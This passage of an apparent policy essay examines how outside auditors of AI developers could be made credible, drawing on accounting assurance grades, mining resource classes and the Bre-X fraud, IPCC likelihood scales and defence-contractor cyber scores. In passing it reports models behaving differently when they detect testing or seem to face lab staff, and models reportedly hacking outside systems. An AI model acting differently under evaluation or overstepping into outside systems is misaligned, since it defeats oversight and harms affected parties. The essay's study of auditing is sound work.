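The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. (The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI.) Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI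 labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under the deadlines, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check, so the two sides may have to agree on the scope and price of the work without knowing what it involves. The company also writes its own minimum standards, so an auditor could correctly find that it meets them without having any view on whether they are high enough.

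In the best-known criticism of the accord, Desai (2026) writes in *Schellman CEO* that it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favourable result.

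Desai has a commercial interest in this argument because Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from stricter rules about who qualifies. That is a reason to be careful with Desai's remedy, but the four layers do leave a gap. A company can still choose its auditor, pay it, limit the audit's scope and replace the auditor after a bad report. Gujarat's plants could do much the same before the reform.

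### Evidence that only the assessor has seen

An assessor can be fairly independent and still be unable to show the public why it reached its conclusion. METR was in this position in November, after Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the assessment on the grounds that this evidence could speed up other developers.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic to ask the basis for the redactions in METR's report and request the full version. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the redacted material was "highly commercially sensitive" and useful to rivals. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic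 was still assessing.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter also headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but saw no reason why the committee could not read it in confidence, and asked for a copy on those terms by 11 December. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety.

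Byrne seems right that a reason to keep something from competitors is not automatically a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Anthropic had already shown the material to one group of outsiders. It might still worry that each additional reader adds some risk of a leak, but White doesn't make that argument in the letter. Byrne's last point is weaker. If the redacted details would help other developers go faster, keeping them secret could serve public safety as well as Anthropic's profits. Outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more, because both would lead to the same redactions.

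The committee would find even a full copy hard to interpret, since METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure what to make of much of the redacted evidence. The MPs would probably need specialist advisers. They could more easily check whether the redactions were fair, for example by seeing whether Anthropic had redacted more of the alarming evidence than of the reassuring evidence.

Anthropic has promised not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but some critics doubt that this is enough. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the law professor Lilian Edwards, who expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". A neutral person who could read both the redacted and unredacted versions and overrule the company would answer much of this objection. At present, METR can tell readers that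 important evidence is missing but cannot restore it.

Cotra, who works at METR, says outside scientists will usually have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but ideally shouldn't also have to trust its judgement on hard scientific questions. Because of the redactions, readers of the November assessment have to trust both METR's honesty and its judgement.

### Accrediting the assessors

Reformers have proposed making outside assessors more trustworthy through accreditation, in which a recognised body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships before work starts, and undergo independent quality reviews. These rules could exclude a firm that had designed the controls it was assessing.

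Desai acknowledges that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers. There are also too few people to accredit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. A strict entry test would make such teams even harder to assemble, at least for the first few years.

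There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control, so Cotra thinks much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. An accrediting body could test whether assessors follow a standard procedure, but not whether the procedure works. This objection is much weaker for ordinary computer security, where assessors have decades of practice. Accreditation could reasonably start there, so long as customers don't mistake an accredited security review for a finding that the model is safe.

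Official recognition didn't make the credit-rating agencies trustworthy either. The US securities regulator had recognised the largest of them since the 1970s, and many investors could hold only securities with high ratings from a recognised agency. Recognition gave the agencies more customers without removing their reason to please the banks. Accreditation can establish that an assessor is competent, but someone still has to make sure that it works honestly.

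### Checking the checkers

An overseer could repeat some of the auditors' work, as the independent agencies did in Gujarat. If the overseer repeats one assessment in ten, chosen at random, and always recognises a false report, an auditor that files ten false reports has a 65 per cent chance of being caught. That may be enough to deter an auditor that files dozens of reports a year and would lose its licence if caught.

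The numbers are much less favourable for AI. If six companies each have one major audit a year, an overseer that repeats one in ten will repeat an audit about once every 20 months. To have the same effect, it would have to repeat most of the audits, and each repeat could be a large job. METR's November assessment took eleven weeks and covered one question at one company. An overseer could save effort by picking a few conclusions at random from every audit and asking a second team to try to reach them independently from the same records.

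The second team would need to see the same secrets, and developers can fairly object that this makes leaks more likely. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. An assessor with employee-like access to several developers would be a more attractive target than one with access to public models, and its overseer would hold much of the same material.

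Overseers also need enough staff and independence to disagree. The FAA was in effect the overseer of Boeing's authorised employees, and it missed the danger in the flight-control software. Publishing more evidence, as Cotra suggests, would cost less because outside scientists could do some of the overseer's work unpaid. But publication can't replace an overseer where the evidence is confidential.

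### Who pays and who chooses

A third proposal is to pay assessors from a source other than the developer. METR already works this way, although developers give it free use of their models. In August it announced that it had secured commitments of around $71 million in six months. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, which is within Brundage and colleagues' rough range for their third level, auditing six companies would cost $30 million a year. The commitments to METR alone would cover more than two years of these audits, so money is probably less of an obstacle than a shortage of qualified people.

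Donations can stop, however, and donors may have their own views about AI. A levy on developers would be steadier and closer to Gujarat's central pool. Developers would pay into a fund, and someone else would hire the auditors. The developers would probably object to paying for critics they hadn't chosen, and whoever ran the fund would have a lot of power over the auditors. gulzar05's point also applies, because an arrangement that works while the researchers fund it still needs a permanent source of money.

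An assessor depends on a developer for more than payment. Anthropic's update on independent evaluators lists independence among the qualities evaluators need, and rules out holding shares in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator with no shares and no fee still needs the company's permission to do its work. If METR published something that Anthropic thought unfair, Anthropic could invite a different evaluator next time. In Gujarat, plants could no longer choose or pay their auditors. An AI levy that let developers keep choosing their assessors would change only how the assessors are paid.

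Random assignment would be harder for AI, because very few teams could examine a leading developer in depth. If there are only three such teams and each developer may reject one as a competitor's adviser or a security risk, two remain. Choosing randomly between them would still be better than letting the developer pick the one it expects to be more lenient.

### Rotating the assessors

Assessors can also become too sympathetic to a company that doesn't pay them. Chiodo describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Friday nights, and then find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. Edwards calls embedding auditors in a company "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". This objection applies fairly directly to METR's new employee-like access at Anthropic, although nobody has shown that METR has softened a finding because of that access.

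Rotation is the usual way to keep outside assessors independent. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must hand over to another partner after five years. AI developers could also be required to change their assessors, perhaps every year or two, since AI moves much faster than accounting.

The main drawback of rotating assessors is lost knowledge. Chiodo argues that giving auditors a million documents is no more useful than giving them none, and that they mostly need access to people. Learning whom to ask takes time, and a new team would have to start again while the systems kept changing. A developer that chose each successor could also use rotation as a pretext to remove a strict assessor. Rotating individual staff within an assessing organisation would keep more of the knowledge, but would do less to counter the organisation's wish to be invited back.

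Embedding may affect the model as well as the assessors. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An assessor who uses an employee's account might therefore get slightly more cautious answers than the public does. Rotation would not help with that, but an assessor could run the same tests from ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

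### Internal audit and government testing

An internal audit team avoids several of these problems. Its members can see confidential material without creating another place it could leak from, and they already know whom to ask. The second layer of the White House accord relies on such a team. But a company sets its internal auditors' pay and decides whether to listen to them. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, staff had anticipated trouble, and better detection alone would not have been enough.

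The accord partly addresses this by having the internal team report to an independent board committee. The committee's members still owe their main duty to the company, and a public rating they approved would remain first-party. Internal audit is more useful as a source of evidence for outsiders. An external assessor could ask for every warning the internal team raised in the past year and check what happened to each one.

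Government testers don't need a developer's fees, and they can have powers or classified knowledge that private assessors lack. In UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a written answer of 3 December, Chris Elmore of the Foreign Office told MPs that the UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release. In the US, under an executive order that Trump signed in June, the government encourages developers to give it and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days.

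Thirty days is long enough for focused tests of dangerous abilities, and a successful attack in that time would be convincing evidence. Thirty days is short for judging a developer's security or its internal use of the model. Taxpayers also have to fund salaries that can attract people from AI companies, or the testers will fall behind the models.

Critics of the American arrangement object mainly to its secrecy. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates objected to a confidential review process and urged Trump to publish the framework behind it. If the criteria are secret, a model that passes has no certified level under the definition used here, even if the tests were excellent. The government could publish its criteria and general conclusions while keeping the details of dangerous tests confidential.

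Governments also have their own interests. Basu writes that Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Officials who want their country's companies to win may be reluctant to fail one of those companies' models. A tester that was independent of ministers and had the right to publish its results would be easier to believe. It would also need a legal right of access. The June order only encourages developers to take part, so a developer that disliked its last result could withhold its next model from testing.

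## How other fields label uncertain findings

An assessor with full access and the right to publish still has to tell readers how certain the conclusion is. Accountants, mining geologists and climate scientists have used standard labels to do this for decades. Readers often misunderstood those labels, and would probably misunderstand labels on AI assessments in some of the same ways.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

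Accountants offer two grades of assurance. An audit of a company's accounts gives the higher grade, reasonable assurance, according to *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes accountants' international standards. Limited assurance takes less work and gives less confidence.

Accountants have mostly worked under a general standard, ISAE 3000, for reports other than financial accounts. The IAASB has now written a separate standard, ISSA 5000, for sustainability reports, which cover topics such as a company's emissions and water use. It will replace ISAE 3000 for these reports in jurisdictions that adopt it. ACCA expects ISSA 5000 to apply in most jurisdictions to reporting periods that start on or after 15 December 2026.

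Accountants word their conclusions differently for limited and reasonable assurance, as the model texts in IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) show. An accountant giving limited assurance describes the result of a search, writing that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the report is materially wrong (wrong enough to influence readers' decisions). An accountant giving reasonable assurance judges the report itself, writing that "in our opinion" it is fairly presented.

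The work behind them differs too. The table draws on IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025).

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the company's controls | May rely on asking people | Must also observe the controls or inspect documents |
| The company's own search for risks | Learns which risks the company found | Also judges whether the company searched properly |
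| Where the accountant looks for errors | In each disclosure as a whole | In the separate claims within a disclosure, such as that a figure is complete |
| If the planned checks find nothing wrong | Can stop there | Can stop only with enough evidence for a positive opinion |

Suppose a company reports that its factories used 10 per cent less water this year. For limited assurance, an accountant might ask the manager how staff read the meters, and check whether the fall is plausible given the factories' output. For reasonable assurance, the accountant might also visit some factories, compare meter readings with water bills and test whether anyone could have changed the figures.

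When an accountant giving limited assurance finds a suspicious figure, the IAASB requires a "deep dive" that continues until the accountant can conclude either that a material error is unlikely or that there is one. An error found this way can be as well established as one found in a full audit. Limited assurance and a full audit differ most when the accountant finds nothing. Similarly, a light AI audit can give firm evidence of danger but only weak evidence of safety.

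Two reports that both give limited assurance could also rest on very different amounts of work. Limited assurance ranges from raising readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. The IAASB sets no minimum number of checks and, unlike the engineers who define safety integrity levels, attaches no probabilities to its grades. To help readers tell these reports apart, the accountant must summarise the checks performed, and the IAASB warns against describing them in an "overstated or embellished" way.

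### What readers make of the two grades

Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what an audit provides. For example, an auditor gives an opinion only on whether a company's accounts are fairly presented, but many people assume that a clean audit means the company is free of fraud or in no danger of going bankrupt.

In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested whether a similar gap exists for limited assurance. They recruited 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students, who stood in for ordinary investors. Participants read a fictional electronics company's account of how it had cut its water use, and an accountant's report giving either limited or reasonable assurance. They then rated their confidence in the account from 1 to 11.

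| Average confidence | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 5.80 | 7.52 | 1.72 |
| Investors | 6.49 | 7.38 | 0.89 |

The investors noticed the difference between the grades, but they adjusted their confidence only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups were about equally confident with reasonable assurance, but the investors were more confident than the auditors with limited assurance.

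Real investors probably notice less than the participants did. Bhaskar and colleagues asked participants questions about the report, and anyone who answered wrongly got feedback and had to try again. Most readers of a company's annual report get no such help. The evidence for the gap is also fairly weak, since the difference between the two groups' adjustments only just reached statistical significance on a one-tailed test. The auditors' ratings are only a benchmark, because the company was fictional and there was no true answer to how much confidence its figures deserved.

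In an earlier experiment, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) showed assurance reports to 436 American investors (*The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*). When the sustainability assurance came in a separate report, investors found the company's information more credible and were more willing to invest with limited assurance, the lower grade, than with reasonable assurance. When it was combined with the assurance on the company's finances, the grade made no difference. Dilla and colleagues suggest that slight changes in wording may lead investors to mistake the lower grade for the higher one.

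Investors in both experiments trusted limited assurance too much, but they trusted it more than reasonable assurance only in the earlier one. Differences in the reports' wording may explain why the results differed. Neither experiment gives much reason to expect the public to understand a label such as "limited assurance" on an AI audit. The word "reasonable" may not help, since in everyday speech a reasonable effort is a modest one.

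Companies that can choose a grade of assurance mostly choose the lower one. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a survey of the thousand largest listed American companies in which fewer than 10 per cent of those publishing sustainability reports had obtained reasonable assurance, the higher grade. If AI developers could choose between two grades of audit, many would probably also choose the cheaper one, and readers would rarely see the higher grade for comparison.

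### Using accountants' grades for AI

ACCA and EY describe how an accountant could use ISAE 3000 to assess the way a developer manages its AI, with ISO/IEC 42001 as the criteria. They warn that vague or subjective criteria can make it difficult to give any assurance. A safety level such as "low risk" has this problem because there is no agreement on how much risk counts as low. An accountant could perhaps give reasonable assurance that a developer ran the tests it describes, but would struggle to give the same assurance about the rating.

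The IAASB allows accountants to give different grades to different parts of the same report, as long as readers can see which grade applies to which part. An AI assessor could likewise give reasonable assurance on how often a filter blocked a list of test requests, limited assurance on the developer's security, and none on a forecast of the next model's capabilities. A single grade for the whole report would have to be the lowest of these to avoid overstating the assurance for some parts.

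Accountants also have to ask whether a company has fairly chosen which subjects to report on. In one of the IAASB's examples, a mining company reports on how it contributes to the United Nations' development goals but leaves out the goal on life below water. An accountant who doesn't know that the company's mines could be contaminating water may not think to question the omission. AI developers choose which threat models to rate, so an assessor who checks only the published ratings could similarly miss an important omission.

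However, accountants have some advantages over AI assessors. Money leaves records outside the company, so an auditor who doubts a company's bank balance can ask the bank. A model's dangerous ability may leave no record until someone uses it. Companies with false accounts also often have to correct them or go bankrupt, and over many decades accountants have learned from these failures which warning signs matter. "Nothing has come to our attention" is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who knows what to look for, and AI assessors are still working that out.

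### Inferred, indicated and measured ore

Mining companies have to tell investors how much metal is in the ground long before anyone digs it up. They drill narrow holes, test the rock that comes out and estimate what lies between the holes. The estimate can be badly wrong if the holes are too far apart or the ore is patchy.

In Australia and New Zealand, listed companies have to report such estimates under the JORC Code, named after the Joint Ore Reserves Committee. The committee first published the code in 1989. The 2012 edition is still in force, although JORC (2026) was finalising a new one in March. JORC (2012) has three classes of mineral resources, which are deposits that a company has reasonable prospects of mining profitably one day.

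| Class of resource | What the evidence has to do | What the resource can become |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred | "Imply but not verify" that the ore continues between the samples | Nothing, until further exploration raises its class |
| Indicated | Allow a geologist to assume that it continues | A probable reserve |
| Measured | Confirm that it continues | A proved reserve, or a probable one if other matters are uncertain |

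A reserve is the part of a resource that a company could mine at a profit, given what it knows about costs, prices, permits and processing. Investors and lenders care about reserves because they are the basis for building a mine. JORC expects further exploration to move most inferred resources up a class, but forbids companies to convert them into reserves before that happens. A company with 2 million ounces of measured gold, 3 million indicated and 10 million inferred can truthfully describe a resource of 15 million ounces, but at most 5 million could count towards its reserves.

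In mining, "indicated" is a middle grade with its own requirements, and an indicated resource is good enough for planning a mine. An "indicative" safety level, as defined here, is one that fails a condition of certification, and the evidence behind it may be anything from a guess to a working cyberattack. A geologist who saw "indicative" on an AI rating might therefore think the evidence was moderately good.

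A "Competent Person" has to judge which class applies and sign the documents behind the estimate. The classes have no fixed distance between drill holes, because a distance that suits a thick, even coal seam would be far too wide for scattered gold. The person must have at least five years of relevant experience and belong to a professional body that can suspend or expel its members. The company has to publish the person's name and get their written consent to the "form and context" in which it uses their work, so it cannot present a cautious estimate as a confident one without their agreement.

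Under JORC, the Competent Person may be a full-time employee of the company, as long as the company discloses this. A measured resource signed by an employee would not be certified under the definition used here, however good the drilling was. JORC relies instead on the fact that employees who sign a careless estimate risk their professional standing. AI has no equivalent profession, so although Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is publicly known, no professional body could expel the officer for approving a bad risk report.

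JORC also restricts how companies select the results they report. They may not publish a few rich samples without giving context, and they must explain why they left out any drill holes. They must give an early guess at a deposit's size, which JORC calls an exploration target, as a range and may not use it as a headline. JORC discourages calling an estimate "JORC compliant" because the code covers how companies report estimates, not how they calculate them.

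### Bre-X

None of these classes helps if the samples are false. In the mid-1990s a small Canadian company, Bre-X, announced a huge gold deposit at Busang, in the Indonesian part of Borneo. By February 1997 it put the deposit at about 71 million ounces, and the company's market value peaked at around 6 billion Canadian dollars.

The American mining company Freeport-McMoRan, which was about to become a partner in the project, drilled its own holes beside some of Bre-X's. It found almost no gold and announced this in March 1997. In May an independent consultancy, Strathcona, concluded that there was no worthwhile deposit and that someone had falsified thousands of samples by adding gold to the crushed rock before it reached the laboratory.

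Several outsiders had worked on Bre-X's estimates without noticing the fraud. The laboratory correctly measured the gold in the samples it received, and an engineering firm, Kilborn, calculated the size of the deposit from Bre-X's data. But they all depended on samples that Bre-X controlled. Mining companies normally cut each length of drilled rock in two and keep half for later testing. Bre-X had crushed nearly all of its rock, which left very little to recheck.

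Canadian regulators responded with a stricter rule, National Instrument 43-101, which took effect in 2001. A "Qualified Person", similar to JORC's Competent Person, must take responsibility for a company's technical information. For a full technical report, this person normally has to visit the site and describe how they verified the data. They generally have to be independent of the company when it publishes its first resource estimate for an important property, or an estimate at least twice as large as the last one, though established producers are exempt from the independence requirement. Companies also may not add inferred resources to the other classes.

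The regulators demanded independent estimates only when investors were most likely to get excited and had the least history to go on. An AI regulator could likewise require an outside assessment when a developer first rates a new kind of risk or makes a rating much more favourable, and let the developer do routine updates itself.

Bre-X also shows why the source of an assessor's evidence matters. An AI assessor who reads only a developer's internal report is in much the same position as Kilborn, even if the developer is honest, because the assessor can check the reasoning but has to accept the data. Running new tests on the model is closer to what Freeport did. Keeping complete logs, like keeping half the rock, allows evidence to be checked later. When Anthropic discovered that its filters had been off, it could search for misuse only because it had kept the transcripts.

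### What ore and AI models have in common

The difference between a resource and a reserve is similar to the difference between what a model can do and the risk it poses. A resource is the mineral in the ground, and a company must also consider costs, permits and prices before calling any of it a reserve. A developer likewise has to consider a model's safeguards and the people who might misuse it before turning a capability finding into a risk rating. JORC lets a company classify a measured resource as only a probable reserve if costs, permits or prices are uncertain. Developers could similarly avoid giving a confident risk rating when the evidence about a model's safeguards is poor, even if they have tested its abilities very well.

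The ban on converting inferred resources is probably the most useful idea to borrow. Companies can still publish early estimates, which investors may find helpful, but they can't use those estimates for decisions that need better evidence. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a rating based on a staff survey, but would need stronger evidence before relaxing its safeguards.

The evidence requirements for each class are much harder to transfer to AI. If samples from two drill holes 50 metres apart both contain two grams of gold per tonne, a geologist who understands the rock has good reason to expect about the same in between. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting how a model will respond to a prompt that is similar to two they have tested. A model may refuse two dangerous requests and then answer a third that differs from them by a few words, so "measured" would be too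 strong a label for most claims about what a model will refuse.

The gold in a rock also stays the same whether or not it is being tested, but some AI models can tell when they are in a test and may behave differently. At Busang, people had to tamper with the samples to fool the geologists. A model could in principle give misleading results without anyone at the company doing anything wrong, and a new test, the equivalent of Freeport's new drill holes, might not expose this because the model could recognise that test too.

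Mining companies can test their estimation methods by comparing their estimates with what they later recover, such as 3 million ounces from a deposit estimated at 5 million. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the proposed update to the JORC Code would require operating mines to make this comparison, though some people in the industry have questioned how practical that is. With results from enough mines, geologists can find out how often indicated resources turn out as expected.

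Nobody can build up a similar record for AI catastrophes, because a "very low" rating will probably be followed by no catastrophe whether the real risk is one in a million or one in fifty. But developers could record how often their smaller predictions are right, such as how long a new safeguard will last before someone gets round it, or what the next model will score on a test. Readers would have reason to doubt the larger claims of a developer that often gets these wrong, though a developer with a good record may still be wrong about catastrophes.

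### Confidence and likelihood in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body that reviews climate research, uses separate scales for how likely something is and how good the evidence is. Mastrandrea and colleagues set out the current system in a 2010 guidance note for IPCC authors.

Authors first judge the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement between studies as low, medium or high. They use these two judgments to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, and the levels do not stand for probabilities. If the authors can also put a probability on the finding, they choose a term from the likelihood scale.

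| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

A coin toss and a boxing match show why someone might want both scales. A fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, and we can have very high confidence in that figure because many people have tossed coins. Someone who knows nothing about two boxers might also give each a 50 per cent chance of winning, but with very low confidence, since seeing their records could change the figure to 90 per cent for one of them.

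The IPCC's 2013 report states with "medium confidence" that 1983 to 2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. "Likely" means there is at least a 66 per cent chance that the claim is true, and "medium confidence" means the evidence for that judgement is only moderately good. When the report gives a likelihood with no level of confidence, readers can assume that confidence is high or very high.

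Authors do not always use the two scales well. In its 2007 report, the IPCC gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the current rate of melting continued. In January 2010 it admitted that this date was poorly substantiated. Later that year the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements that had little evidence. Some of those statements were also so vague that they were hard to disprove. In its 2010 guidance, the IPCC asks authors to explain the evidence and agreement behind their confidence, so readers can at least see when there is little of either.

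### How readers understand "very likely"

Even a carefully chosen term can mislead readers who don't know what it stands for. In a 2009 experiment by Budescu, Broomell and Por, 223 volunteers in the United States read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated what probabilities the terms in them were meant to convey. Some saw only the terms, some also had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw a numerical range beside each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

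Many of the volunteers' estimates fell outside the ranges the IPCC intended, even when they had the table in front of them. Printing the numbers in the sentence brought the estimates closer to those ranges. Apparently, people often don't look up a definition, or they do and still rely on what the word ordinarily means to them.

In 2014, Budescu, Por, Broomell and Smithson published a much larger version of an earlier study, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages. One group read sentences in the IPCC's usual format, with the definitions kept apart from the text, and another saw the numbers beside the terms. With the usual format, people in every country tended to choose probabilities closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, so their estimates were too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". Putting the numbers beside the terms reduced this tendency,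 helped people to tell the terms apart and made answers in different languages more alike, but many people still gave estimates outside the intended range.

The mistakes can be large. If a writer means a 95 per cent chance and a reader understands 75 per cent, the reader thinks the event is five times as likely not to happen as the writer does. Carelessness may partly explain why readers' estimates shift towards the middle, because a guess at the meaning of a 95 per cent term can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. Carelessness would not explain why the numbers helped, though, unless they also made readers more careful.

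### Using the IPCC's scales for AI

AI assessors could fairly easily rate likelihood and confidence separately. Anthropic came close to doing this in its February verdict on novel weapons, and METR did something similar when it graded Anthropic's reasoning separately from its claims. If Anthropic had used two scales in August, its new misalignment rating would have been easier to interpret.

The IPCC's likelihood terms would not suit AI safety assessments well because they are too coarse for rare disasters. Anthropic called undetected severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", which on the IPCC's scale allows a probability of up to 10 per cent. Few people would accept that for a possible catastrophe. Even "exceptionally unlikely" covers anything from zero to 1 per cent, so it would apply to a risk of 1 per cent a year as well as a risk of one in a million a year. Over 30 years, the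 first adds up to a 26 per cent chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.99³⁰), while the second adds up to almost nothing.

AI developers would need extra terms for much smaller probabilities, and they usually lack the evidence to choose between them. The experiments by Budescu and colleagues suggest that printing numbers helps readers understand what the authors meant, but this only works if the authors had a number in mind. A developer that decides on "very low" after a staff discussion may not have one, and adding "less than 0.1%" afterwards would make the rating look more carefully calculated than it was.

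"Agreement" would also mean less in an AI risk report. The IPCC can compare results from research groups in many countries that use different instruments and computer models, and outside experts and governments send thousands of comments on its drafts. If several of these groups get the same answer, they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. Employees of one AI company are more likely to share a mistake, because they have usually seen the same tests and talked to the same colleagues. An outside reviewer adds some independence, but less if the reviewer relies on the company's data.

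Climate scientists can also check old projections against the temperatures that followed, and the physics of the atmosphere has not changed since they made those projections. An AI developer may replace its best model within months, so by the time anyone knows whether a forecast about that model was right, the developer is probably making forecasts about another one with different abilities and safeguards.

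## Rules on claiming a level and penalties for false claims

A company that reports a false security score to the US Department of Defense risks a lawsuit, a heavier penalty than the criticism and correction a climate scientist risks by writing "very likely" on thin evidence. The department has collected contractors' self-assessed scores for years, and its experience is probably the closest working model for regulating the levels AI developers give themselves.

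### Scores from −203 to 110

Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified defence information must put 110 security controls in place, such as requiring a second form of identification at login. A contractor with all of them scores 110. Each missing control lowers the score by one, three or five points, depending on how much harm the gap could do, and the lowest possible score is −203.

The department also graded its confidence in each score. The grades appear in *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), a standard DFARS clause for defence contracts.

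| Assessment | Who does it | What they do | Confidence in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | The contractor | Reviews its own security plan | Low |
| Medium | The government | Reviews the contractor's assessment and documents, and asks questions | Medium |
| High | The government | Does all this, and checks that the controls are in place as the plan describes | High |

A self-assessment was graded "Low" simply "because it is a self-generated score", so a careful contractor got the same grade as a careless one. According to the Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), the grades reflect how deep the assessment went. In practice they also reflect who carried it out. "Low" is therefore an imprecise label, but officials can apply it without studying any evidence, and it gives people who see only the number a warning that AI developers' ratings lack.

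The government is the contractors' customer, so even a High assessment is second-party. A Medium assessment resembles METR's October review of Anthropic's misalignment rating.

Two smaller features of the clause would also suit AI. Contractors had to state when they expected to reach 110, which kept their plans separate from their current score, and assessments normally expired after three years. One weakness is that the department's database shows only the total, so a score of 95 could mean three of the most serious gaps or fifteen of the least serious.

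### MORSECORP's 104

MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. On the 313-point scale, MORSECORP had claimed about 98 per cent of the available points when it had about 19 per cent. It left the 104 in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

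MORSECORP agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. It also admitted that it had no consolidated security plan from January 2018 to January 2021. A self-assessment is supposed to review that plan, so any plan the company reviewed was at most a few weeks old. The "Low" label meant that officials should not put much weight on the 104, but they could not learn from it that the score was wrong by 246 points.

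A whistleblower brought the case and received $851,000 of the settlement. Under the False Claims Act, private individuals can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. The Act covers companies that know a claim is false, deliberately avoid finding out whether it is, or recklessly disregard the truth. A contractor that makes up a score can therefore be liable even if it never learns the real one.

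Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) notes that this was the first such settlement based on a contractor's failure to re-evaluate its score and promptly update it. A developer could similarly fail to update a safety level. It might rate a model "very low" in good faith and discover months later that a filter was off. If it then leaves the rating up, it is overclaiming, even though the original error was honest.

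### Outside certification, begun and suspended

The department set up the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to check that contractors had the required controls. Level 1 covers basic protections, and contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers the 110 controls, and either the contractor or an accredited outside firm does the assessment. Government assessors handle Level 3. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the department expected 35 per cent of its industrial base to need outside certification at Level 2, and only 2 per cent to be able to self-assess at that level.

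The department planned to introduce these requirements in phases, but suspended most of them in July 2026.

| Phase | Planned start | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| II | November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| III | November 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
| IV | November 2028 | Full implementation | Suspended |

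Under the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures*, officials may ask only for self-assessments in new contracts during the suspension and must remove outside-certification requirements from existing contracts. The government still carries out some assessments itself.

The department's main reasons were cost and a shortage of assessors. Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* reports that more than 100,000 contractors would eventually have needed assessments, far more than the accredited firms could handle. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US government's audit office, had urged the department in March to deal with external factors that could impede the programme.

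The cost figures give only limited support for the suspension. The Small Business Administration estimates that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. Most of the cost would then come from meeting the standard and documenting it, which contractors must still do.

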